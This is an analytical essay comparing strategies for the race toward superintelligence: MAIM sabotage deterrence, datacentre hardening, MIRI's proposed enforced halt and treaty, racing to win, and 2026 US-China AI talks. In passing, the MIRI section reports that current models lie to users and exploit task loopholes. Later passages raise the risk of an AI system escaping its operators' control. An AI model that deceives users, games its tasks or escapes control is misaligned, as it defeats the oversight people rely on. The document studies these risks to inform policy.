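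In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller divides the ways of averting an attack on AI development into protecting the targets, threatening to respond, and reassuring or rewarding the potential attacker. Protection includes intercepting attacks, concealing sites, hardening them and keeping spare capacity, including in allied countries. An attacker could go after chip factories, power stations or researchers, and the right defence depends on the target. Reinforcing a datacentre with concrete may help it survive a missile, but will not stop hackers or keep employees from taking bribes.

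Mueller acknowledges that protection has drawbacks. A government pays for most of it in advance, whether or not anyone attacks, and tighter security makes research less efficient. The government also has a great deal to protect, and an attacker can target whatever it has missed. Mueller's category of protection includes striking first at a rival's means of attack, which he warns could start a major war. A government that did this in the name of resilience would bring back much of the danger that Rideout is supposed to avoid.

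*Analytical Evaluation Report* describes two new bodies that Frelinger and Mueller propose, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The reviewer suspects that new agencies would slow decisions, and doubts that a programme of hardening, dispersal and duplicated facilities could be "relatively low-cost". The doubt about cost is reasonable given Mueller's own account of the expense, although almost any such programme would cost far less than a great-power war.

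The reviewer also sees a contradiction in claiming that states cannot tell when a rival is close to AGI while relying on a new intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of AI early. This objection is stronger for cyberweapons, which may give no sign that they exist until someone uses them, than for physical weapons, which a state has to build, test and deploy, often in view of satellites.

### The dispute over protecting datacentres

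Both camps would agree that datacentres are vulnerable today, but they disagree about whether to keep them that way. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival superintelligence projects to stay "visible and vulnerable", so that nobody can complete a bid for monopoly behind strong defences. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller, writing for RAND, want datacentres to be able to survive an attack, so that launching one gains nothing. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly proposes making AI systems more expensive to "take out".

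Leaving datacentres exposed mainly serves the balance between states. If they are hardened so that an attack would probably fail, a frightened government has less reason to attack and its rival has less reason to fear an attack, so hardening mainly serves crisis stability.

Each side can find support in the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues treat a fortified datacentre like a missile shield, while the RAND analysts treat it more like a hardened missile silo, which calms a crisis by removing the reward for a surprise attack. Neither comparison quite fits, because a datacentre that survives an attack may go on making its owner more powerful, whereas a missile in a silo only allows its owner to hit back.

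A simple calculation shows when hardening would work. Let *p* be the chance that an attack stops the project, *B* the value the attacker places on stopping it, and *C* the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. The attack is worthwhile if

*p* × *B* > *C*.

Suppose *B* is 100 and *C* is 20. If the attack has a 60% chance of success, its expected benefit is 60 and the attacker goes ahead. If hardening cuts the chance to 10%, the expected benefit falls to 10 and the attacker holds back. But if the attacker believes that the project will soon give its rival a strategic monopoly, it may value stopping the project at 1,000. Even a 10% chance is then worth 100, and the attack looks worthwhile again. Hardening also does little to deter attacks that require very little of the attacker. Mueller notes that an attacker who risks almost nothing has little reason to hold back even if the odds of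 success are tiny, and some ways of attacking AI take very few resources.

Partial hardening could be worse than either policy, since protection against hackers alone would leave rivals with only missile strikes. RAND's approach therefore needs broad protection, which would take years to build. In that time, a rival might conclude that its chance to act was disappearing. *Analytical Evaluation Report* also warns that Beijing could interpret American hardening as preparation for a breakout.

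Hendrycks and colleagues prefer large, remote datacentres, while Mazarr would disperse AI infrastructure so that an attacker would have to find and hit many more sites. Dispersal makes a successful attack harder, but it could also expose more people to an attack.

American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommends designating AI datacentres as America's 17th critical infrastructure sector, with federal minimum standards for physical and cyber security. It also calls for more datacentres and faster approval of the energy projects to power them, because a concentrated industry has single points of failure on a national scale. Common security standards might be acceptable to both camps, because MAIM also requires keeping out terrorists and small hostile states. Extra datacentres would make an attack less damaging, but they would also affect the pace of AI, because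 few companies would leave expensive chips idle as spare capacity, and using them would add to the compute available for research.

### If superintelligence arrives gradually

Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply to the RAND critics is that any race for superintelligence carries the dangers of poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, with or without MAIM. They add that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would invite panic.

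They are right that MAIM does not cause poor intelligence. But a public policy of attacking certain projects gives developers a new reason to conceal them and finish them quickly. The reply also assumes that rivals would be close to attacking anyway. Mueller points out that China might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies make the discoveries and then putting them to better use. In that case, China would want to steal American research and would have good reason not to interrupt it.

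The case against MAIM would be stronger if advanced AI arrived gradually. If each advance changed the balance only slightly, no single step would justify an attack, and hardening would have a good chance of deterring one because *B* would stay small. Exposed datacentres would still be vulnerable, though, including in a war over something else. In a conflict over Taiwan, for example, Mueller suggests that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions.

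Slow change is also risky, because many small steps could add up to an enormous lead, and a state that tolerated each of them might wait too long to act. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because competitors neglect safety and security. Gradual progress would ease Brundage's worry but prolong the period Kreps fears, so Mazarr's reassurance measures would have to work for many years.

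If a recursion produced superintelligence in a few months, RAND's approach would look much weaker. Protected datacentres would allow the leader to finish, and new countermeasures might arrive too late. *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that riding out such a transition might "merely postpone strategic irrelevance". MAIM has an advantage here if rivals notice the recursion in time. If the recursion took only days, neither approach would leave rivals enough time.

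James Fearon's chapter in the same collection gives the RAND analysts' case some support even if they are wrong about speed. He argues that a country with well-prepared nuclear forces could resist conquest, and most coercion over vital interests, even by a rival that had AGI and a far stronger economy. If so, falling behind would be damaging but survivable, and a government would not have to act at once. For Rideout, this makes protecting the nuclear deterrent at least as important as protecting datacentres.

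Governments will act on their beliefs about AI competition, which may be wrong. Mazarr reports that American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He acknowledges that crossing a single dramatic threshold could change their minds. Until then, leaders in both countries have little reason to attack, but a public campaign to prepare for sabotage could give them a reason.

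## The case that only an enforced halt would be stable

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, thinks that if developers keep using present methods, they will build a superintelligence that nobody controls, however steadily they proceed. Well-defended datacentres would not protect anyone from such a system. MIRI wants governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide and to enforce the halt.

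MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best humans for long. Its example is the board game Go, where programs went in about a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The paper also argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that the result would be lethal. MIRI therefore expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

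The case for an enforced halt depends heavily on the claim about wrong goals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers do not write an AI's goals into its code. Training adjusts billions of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights how the model would act in situations unlike its training. Current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent it.

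If MIRI is right, slowing AI progress helps only if people solve alignment in the extra time. Suppose alignment needs 15 more years of research. Racing to superintelligence in 4 years would then end in disaster, and so would steady progress that reaches it in 10. If alignment needs only 8 years, the steady pace is slow enough. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, so Scher and colleagues want a halt with no fixed end, although they accept that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

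Many experts are less pessimistic than MIRI and put the chance of extinction at around 10%. Scher and colleagues argue that even that would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. But a government could agree with the 10% estimate and still prefer to slow down. If a slower pace cut the risk to 2%, some governments would accept that risk to keep the benefits of AI.

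### Testing MAIM against the conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis, a co-author of the proposed agreement, had examined MAIM seven months earlier in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that states will not sit idle while a rival builds superintelligence, but doubts that their version of deterrence would work.

His example of ordinary deterrence is the American effort to dissuade China from invading Taiwan. The red line, which triggers a response, is the start of a large attack. The threat is military intervention and severe economic penalties. For such a threat to succeed, Abecassis lists seven conditions:

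1. The other side cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is believable.
5. Its will to do so is believable.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other side could gain.
7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

MAIM's biggest weakness is its red line, the start of a recursion. A developer could hand over slightly more of its research to AI each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. This tactic, called salami slicing, also complicates deterrence over Taiwan, although an invasion fleet there would be obvious.

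Monitoring the line would be difficult even for the company doing the research, and a foreign intelligence service would know less. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, and they can keep improving a model after its main training. AI skills also tend to advance together, so a model built for programming will probably be better at AI research too. Abecassis concludes that a workable line would have to cover frontier models in general, including many that Hendrycks and colleagues want to permit.

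He also finds it circular to use threats to obtain inspections. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it needs a believable threat to get the inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, but the other side would have good reason to resist such threats as blackmail.

It is also doubtful that sabotage can stop a project. A developer whose model has been corrupted can restore the last good copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's AI projects, which slowed AI development on both sides but never halted it. He counts this against MAIM, because a delay does not deny anyone superintelligence. Yet slower progress is fairly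 close to what Hendrycks and colleagues promise, though a few games may not show what real sabotage would do.

A developer may doubt that anyone would have the will to order an open attack, because it could damage relations and start a wider conflict. Abecassis grants that an escalation ladder might help, because a state could prove its resolve one step at a time.

The possible gains from superintelligence further weaken the threat. A government that expects permanent dominance, or fears that its rival will get it, may see a few months' delay as a minor setback. Its rival would then have to threaten punishment well beyond the AI project, with a much greater risk of war. Abecassis is less certain how leaders would weigh all this, since the prospect of losing a huge investment might make them cautious but fear of falling behind might make them gamble.

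### How long a recursion leaves to respond

MAIM's red line is also weak because it comes so late. Abecassis notes that some people think a recursion could plausibly move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take that speed to mean days to weeks.

Suppose an intelligence agency needs four weeks to notice that AI systems have taken over a rival's AI research and two more to confirm it, and its government needs another week to decide and attack. The attack comes seven weeks after the systems take over the research. If they need three weeks to develop a superintelligence, the rival will have had one for a month by then. If they need a year, 45 weeks will remain, which leaves time for a warning and a second attempt.

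To gain time, states could draw the red line earlier, at the development of models capable of running a recursion. But these would be general frontier models, and their developers might not know in advance which ones could do this. Abecassis would draw the line even earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. He acknowledges that deterrence would then prevent advanced AI development altogether and delay some of its benefits.

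In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja point to the projections that a recursion would take months to years. If one proved too fast, they think inspections and other forms of verification could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be.

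The reply is stronger if a recursion takes years rather than months. In the example above, a two-month recursion would leave less than two weeks after the first attack. Drawing the line earlier would allow more time but forbid more research.

If an intelligence recursion takes days or weeks, MAIM cannot stabilise progress without halting it. States would either have to stop frontier development beforehand or discover the recursion too late to stop it. If it takes a year or more, a red line at the start of the recursion could work and other frontier research could continue, provided that rivals notice the recursion and can keep it disrupted.

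MIRI's case for a halt does not depend on the fastest scenario. Scher and colleagues estimate that automated research could produce a far superhuman AI in "months or a few years", about the same range as Hendrycks and Khoja give. Scher and colleagues want to stop sooner because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a model can automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people use it, which is more intrusive than controlling training. Evidence on how much AI research models can already do therefore matters to MIRI's plan as well as to MAIM.

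MAIM has another problem if recursion is slow. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on AI governance points out that states could give up racing for dominance and still build advanced AI for economic reasons. Some of those systems might be capable enough to escape human control, and a red line against recursion would not prevent them from being built.

### The proposed agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would begin with the United States and China and expand to as many countries as possible. If the United States halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

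The agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring required |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement adds a lower ceiling, 10²³ operations, for further training of a model that already exists.

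These limits are well below the frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the maximum. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the maximum, starting with GPT-4. So a company could keep using its existing models, but could not lawfully train a replacement on the same scale.

Chip owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory had a cluster of roughly that size. Inspectors could track new chips from the few factories that make them. Finding chips already in use would be harder and would require intelligence agencies, power-consumption records and whistleblowers.

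The agreement also restricts research on more efficient training methods and AI chips, because better methods would gradually defeat limits on computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one in about two and a half years to keep the same control over capabilities. A later post by MIRI's governance team suggests that catching up with existing capabilities may get easier by a factor of 60 each year, in which case the limit would have to fall to one chip in about eight months.

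An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and a technical body would track chips and inspect facilities. Both countries' inspectors would have to approve any training run above the lower limit. A country accused of cheating would have five days to respond. Penalties would start with sanctions and visa bans, and the last resort would be a narrow cyber or military attack on the facilities concerned. A country would have to give a year's notice before leaving, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

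People could still use current AI models, and developers could still build specialised systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and industrial automation. The technical body could also authorise some specialised training for medicine or safety.

### Whether this is a halt

For general-purpose frontier models, the agreement is a halt. Businesses could still find new uses for existing models, and specialised systems could improve, so AI would continue to change the economy. But the main source of new capabilities would stop, so the agreement goes beyond even a strict form of stabilisation.

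MIRI's plan still broadly resembles that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Both would allow most uses of AI, forbid a dangerous kind of development, and eventually permit an internationally supervised version of it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods work, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed cautiously. The plans differ most over whether a company could train the next ordinary frontier model to serve customers, which Hendrycks and colleagues would allow and MIRI would not.

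According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research rather than stopping it, because its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence indefinitely.

A halt would help preserve the balance between states by making it harder for anyone to extend a lead, although the United States would have to give up the one it has. Its effect on crises is less clear. Since the agreement lets countries keep their AI chips, one that broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could intervene. Scher and colleagues say that scrapping the chips and the industry that makes them might increase the warning time to a decade or more, but their proposal keeps the chips so that people can continue to use AI. They also acknowledge that leaders who feared a secret project might be tempted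 to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

### Enforcement under both plans

Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium without verification "toothless", and expect states to break any such treaty unless they face the threat of force.

These are strong objections to a voluntary moratorium, but MIRI's agreement includes both verification and force. Abecassis compares it to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. The agreement would allow force against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including countries that had not signed, but only in an emergency or after other measures had failed. Both camps therefore rely on the possibility that one state will attack another's datacentres. Among members, the agreement's limits on chips and training should be easier to check than the start of a recursion.

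The treaty gives less help if the violator is China or the United States. The Executive Council works by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. The other could still attack on its own evidence, subject to the Council's review, but it would be threatening a nuclear power, much as it would under MAIM. Abecassis's doubts about whether sabotage can do more than delay a project would also apply. But the treaty would already have gathered most of the chips into known facilities, which would make them easier to disable.

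Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs. Until a halt is politically possible, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment they would need to stop AI development later. Governments could agree to build it even if they disagree about whether they would ever use it.

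## The case that leading states will keep racing

Both MAIM and MIRI's treaty depend on the leading country choosing not to build something it could build. Some analysts expect that country to keep racing, either because threats of sabotage will not deter it or because it would rather win.

### Seven conditions behind nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear retaliation very likely and a first strike therefore pointless. They judge that four of these conditions are absent for AI and three are uncertain.

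| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | Absent: progress comes in small steps |
| Visible threat | Defenders see missiles coming in time to react | Absent: developers could hide their work, and outsiders could misjudge it |
| Clear attribution | The victim knows who attacked | Absent: AI could imitate another country's code and methods |
| Retaliation survives a first strike | Very likely | Uncertain: nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable |
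| Retaliation succeeds | Very likely | Uncertain: developers can rebuild datacentres or move their work |
| Weapons stay under control | Warheads are inert until someone launches them | Uncertain: an AI system might escape its operators |
| Both sides understand the situation | Yes | Absent: governments do not yet think in these terms |

The comparison is uneven in places. Wildeford and Delaney consider whether a state could recognise a dangerous AI project when they discuss the red line and visibility, but for attribution they consider attacks carried out by AI systems, and ask whom a victim should punish if a swarm of them has no clear operator. MAIM doesn't involve such attacks, as a commenter on the article points out. It involves people sabotaging AI projects, and a missile strike on a datacentre would be easy to attribute.

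A more serious doubt is whether an attack would succeed. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers are learning to spread training across several sites, and that a determined government could put its datacentres underground. An attacker who destroyed one site might cause a crisis without stopping the project.

### Why a rival might not act

Governments currently regard training an AI model as normal and legitimate, but see firing missiles at a datacentre as "beyond the pale". Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM requires governments to see large training runs or datacentres as acts of war. Until then, a country that attacked one would look like the aggressor, and the victim would find it easier to win support for hitting back.

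The rival would also have to be very confident that it was about to be dominated. It could hardly order an attack based on a theory about superintelligence, particularly if its own AI was nearly as good. Wildeford and Delaney describe China as only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. They add that China could probably steal an American model, and that countries could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Any of these would give Chinese leaders a reason to wait. They might wait too long, and the United States would then gain a decisive advantage because nobody had recognised the danger.

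Even a rival that recognised the danger might be afraid to act. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review declared that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American warning to show that an imprecise red line can still make others cautious. If they are right, such a warning would also make China cautious about sabotaging American datacentres. Imprecise red lines would then help a country protect its AI project at least as much as they would help a rival stop it.

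All of this would give American leaders grounds to dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Wildeford and Delaney list that dismissal as a danger too, since China might intend to carry out the threat.

### How a leading state could try to win

Wildeford and Delaney outline an alternative for an American government that rejects MAIM. The government would harden its AI projects against attack, commit in advance to massive retaliation, and conceal how advanced its AI was so that China could not judge where or when to strike.

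The three measures reinforce one another. Hardening and secrecy make an attack less likely to succeed, and the promise of retaliation makes it more dangerous for the attacker. The United States could also begin all three without China's agreement, whereas a stable version of MAIM needs shared red lines, an agreed escalation ladder and some way to verify compliance. Wildeford and Delaney admit that their alternative is risky, but they do not think it is obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without strong coordination, and it leaves open the possibility of a decisive American victory.

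Analysts at RAND also want to harden datacentres, but combined with promises of restraint and more openness about American plans. A government trying to win the race would give its rivals much less reassurance. Hardening would make an attack less likely to succeed, but secrecy about the datacentres would make rivals more afraid of what was inside.

Threats of retaliation also have a credibility problem. An American president might threaten nuclear war over a corrupted training run, then reasonably decide that the run was not worth a war. The threat would be more credible as a response to a missile strike that killed Americans. Threatening massive retaliation therefore protects a project better against open attack than against the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect to come first.

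There is also a moral case for trying to win. A balance between states protects all the governments in it, including authoritarian ones. Wildeford and Delaney write that MAIM would lock in the current balance of power, and that the United States would lose a chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. They offer this as a reason Washington may not want to give up a bid for dominance, but leave open whether it should.

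The moral case can matter more than the risk of war. Delaney's simple comparison of a race with a slowdown treated a shared future and an American-dominated one as equally good. Suppose instead that a shared future is worth only a fraction *v* of an American-dominated one. MAIM is then the better choice if

(1 − *w*) × *s* × *v* > *r*,

where, as before, *w* is the chance of nuclear war under MAIM, *s* the chance of solving alignment during a slowdown and *r* the chance during a race. If a slowdown raises the chance of solving alignment from 50% to 70%, someone who puts *v* below about 0.71 would prefer to race even if MAIM carried no risk of war at all. Someone who feared American domination would put *v* above 1 and be more willing to accept MAIM.

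The case for American dominance also assumes that the United States would remain liberal and democratic without a rival strong enough to restrain it. Voters and courts might not be enough to check a government that controlled a superintelligence. Winning the race would be worthless if nobody could control the resulting system. Wildeford and Delaney share this concern about control, which hardening datacentres does not address.

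The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme would make winning the AI race a national goal rather than an option. The programme would also need much of the protection that Wildeford and Delaney describe, because rivals would know which project to attack.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes two ways to win the AI race. A country can reach superintelligence first, or it can produce the open-weight model, free for anyone to download and alter, that everyone else builds on. Leavy thinks China already leads in open-weight models, and reports that people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. Sabotage could do little about this lead, since nobody can recall a model that is already on other people's computers. But it is hard to see how a lead in downloads could become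 a strategic monopoly, so MAIM's supporters could ignore the contest over open-weight models.

Domestic politics might push a leader towards or away from negotiating. Wildeford and Delaney note that opponents could portray a president who negotiated under threat of sabotage as weak and giving in to blackmail, even if negotiating was wise. Anti-war feeling could instead lead a president to settle when holding firm would have been better.

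### What the Trump administration has said

American officials had to take a public position on slowing AI development in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they shared Amodei's concerns.

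President Trump told reporters the next day that the warnings were exaggerated. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. On 14 September, Trump added that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

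David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, took a slightly different line, telling Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission, MPR News reported. He also suggested that they were worried about being sued if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Leaving companies free to slow down is different from wanting them all to race, but a company that slowed down would have no assurance that its competitors would do the same.

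Trump met President Xi Jinping at the White House later that month. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In their statements, the US calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls them the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence as Hendrycks or MIRI would understand it.

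The US-China talks on AI include no commitment to slow its development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Bessent described the talks in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release, and that Bessent wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". It also reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

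Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the summit that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not let anything "control and stifle" it, as Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reported.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Earlier that week, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in datacentres abroad.

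The agreement on military decisions might make a crisis less dangerous, but it restricts only how armed forces use AI, so companies remain free to develop it as fast as they can. The incident channel could also help, because a government warned promptly about a malfunctioning model would be less likely to mistake the malfunction for an attack. As of 17 November, however, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

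These statements are good evidence that the administration would rather lead than slow down, but weaker evidence that it would ignore a threat of sabotage. Trump was rejecting advice from American executives, and he might respond differently to intelligence that China was preparing to disable American datacentres.

The administration's confidence in its lead is also in tension with the fear of losing it. Bessent said in an interview that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. If so, a short slowdown might hurt the United States less than Johnson suggests. But chips are only part of the competition, and China's models have been much closer to America's than its chips have.

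### What Chinese officials and experts have said

In his essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China on slowing AI, but he also called for continued restrictions on its access to chips and warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Chinese officials responded mainly to the restrictions and the warning. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's commerce ministry, responding to separate American accusations about copying AI models, said that Washington was pursuing a monopoly of the AI industry.

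Beijing does acknowledge dangers from AI. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against such risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

But Xi's public case for AI is mostly economic. Prokerala reports that he told the summit AI and the digital economy were "engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged governments to use AI to upgrade their industries. This emphasis fits Mazarr's report that most Chinese experts expect gradual competition, and it suggests that the Chinese government does not expect one country to win everything within a few years.

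However, Chinese officials' public focus on growth doesn't show whether they would tolerate an American recursion. A Chinese leader who thought the United States was months from a strategic monopoly would have little reason to say so publicly, and might prefer to prepare sabotage quietly.

Chinese leaders have a reason to keep racing whatever they believe about superintelligence. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, said in an article carried by ABC News that each country wants to prevent the other from controlling technology it depends on. Lee also asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips. If the Chinese government agreed to slow down under those restrictions, it might be accepting second place, and no American official has publicly explained why China should accept that.

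### Replies from MAIM's defenders

MAIM's defenders answered some of these objections in comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article. One commenter agrees that a rival has less reason to attack if it is confident that the gap in capability will stay small. But a recursion could turn a small lead in time into a large gap in capability, as in the earlier example of a tenfold speedup. The six-month gap that Wildeford and Delaney describe should therefore do little to reassure China if the United States is about to automate its research.

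If a recursion could turn a six-month lead into one of several years, rivals would have good reason to worry, but an American government that believed this would also have more reason to attempt a recursion. That prospect makes both sabotage and racing more likely, and the outcome depends on whether the sabotage would work.

The same commenter counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would then be part of MAIM, although the developer whose model was stolen could continue its research.

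Attitudes to AI training could also change. A *Superintelligence Strategy* co-author replied that red lines can evolve, and that governments can use official talks, unofficial meetings between experts and other confidence-building measures to explain which projects worry them most. Governments would then not have to treat every large datacentre as a provocation. The co-author's example of a red line is a recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research autonomously. This would probably take months and be detectable.

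In a footnote, Wildeford and Delaney mention a nuclear precedent for governments treating the development of a technology as a provocation in itself. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises a few countries as nuclear-weapon states, and any other country crosses a red line merely by building a nuclear weapon. But that treaty left the existing nuclear powers with their weapons, whereas MAIM requires the most powerful countries to restrain themselves. Wildeford and Delaney also point out that building a nuclear weapon is fairly easy to recognise, which may not be true of a recursion.

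### The conditions that matter for preemption

Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM as preemption, which does not require two of the seven conditions, clear attribution and retaliation that survives a first strike. Attribution remains useful in a crisis, because a victim that blamed the wrong country might attack it. On retaliation, a commenter adds that sabotaging another country's AI project would not generally stop that country from sabotaging yours.

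Nuclear powers could keep missiles for decades because the missiles did nothing by themselves. An AI project, however, might escape its operators' control, and that risk gives other states an additional reason to stop it, which strengthens the case for preemption.

Wildeford and Delaney judge four of MAIM's conditions to be absent: attribution, a clear red line, visibility and mutual understanding. Describing MAIM as preemption removes only the first of these. It still requires the other three, along with a good chance of success, which Wildeford and Delaney consider uncertain.

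The red line and visibility arguably matter more than they did for nuclear weapons, because a country trying to stop a recursion must act on incomplete evidence. The commenter concedes that limited visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. Neither problem seemed urgent to the commenter while security at AI companies was terrible and only a few datacentres did frontier work, but both would eventually need attention.

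Mutual understanding is probably the easiest of the four to improve, and the talks between Washington and Beijing could be a place to start. Without mutual understanding, China might still delay an American project by sabotaging it, but the threat of sabotage could not have deterred the United States from starting it.

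## Whether rivals can tell a dangerous AI project from ordinary use

Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to threaten attacks on AI projects that attempt an unsupervised intelligence recursion, and to leave most other AI work alone. This works only if rivals can tell such a project from ordinary commercial work. If the two look alike from outside, an attack may come too late to stop a recursion, or may hit a company that was only training its next product. If AI companies expect such mistakes, those doing ordinary work will feel threatened too.

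### What outsiders can observe

Jason Ross Arnold calls this MAIM's critical vulnerability in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold still thinks MAIM could work if states could observe each other much better.

Chips, datacentres and the compute they provide are the easiest things to watch. Arnold considers them weak proxies for progress towards superintelligence, because better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company developed in January 2025 for much less than American companies were spending on frontier models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

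DeepSeek's success shows that outsiders can misjudge how good a rival's models are. It is weaker evidence that they would overlook a recursion, which would need enough chips to run thousands of AI researchers and their experiments at once. Counting chips can narrow down which companies could run a recursion, but it can't show whether any is doing so. Arnold imagines American analysts watching China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service.

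Progress may also come in bursts. A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts had a clear picture, and this risk grows the faster AI develops better AI. Arnold worries that governments might attack even if no breakthrough had happened. Each would know that it might miss one and that its rival had the same fear. A government that expected its rival to attack on suspicion might attack first, also on suspicion.

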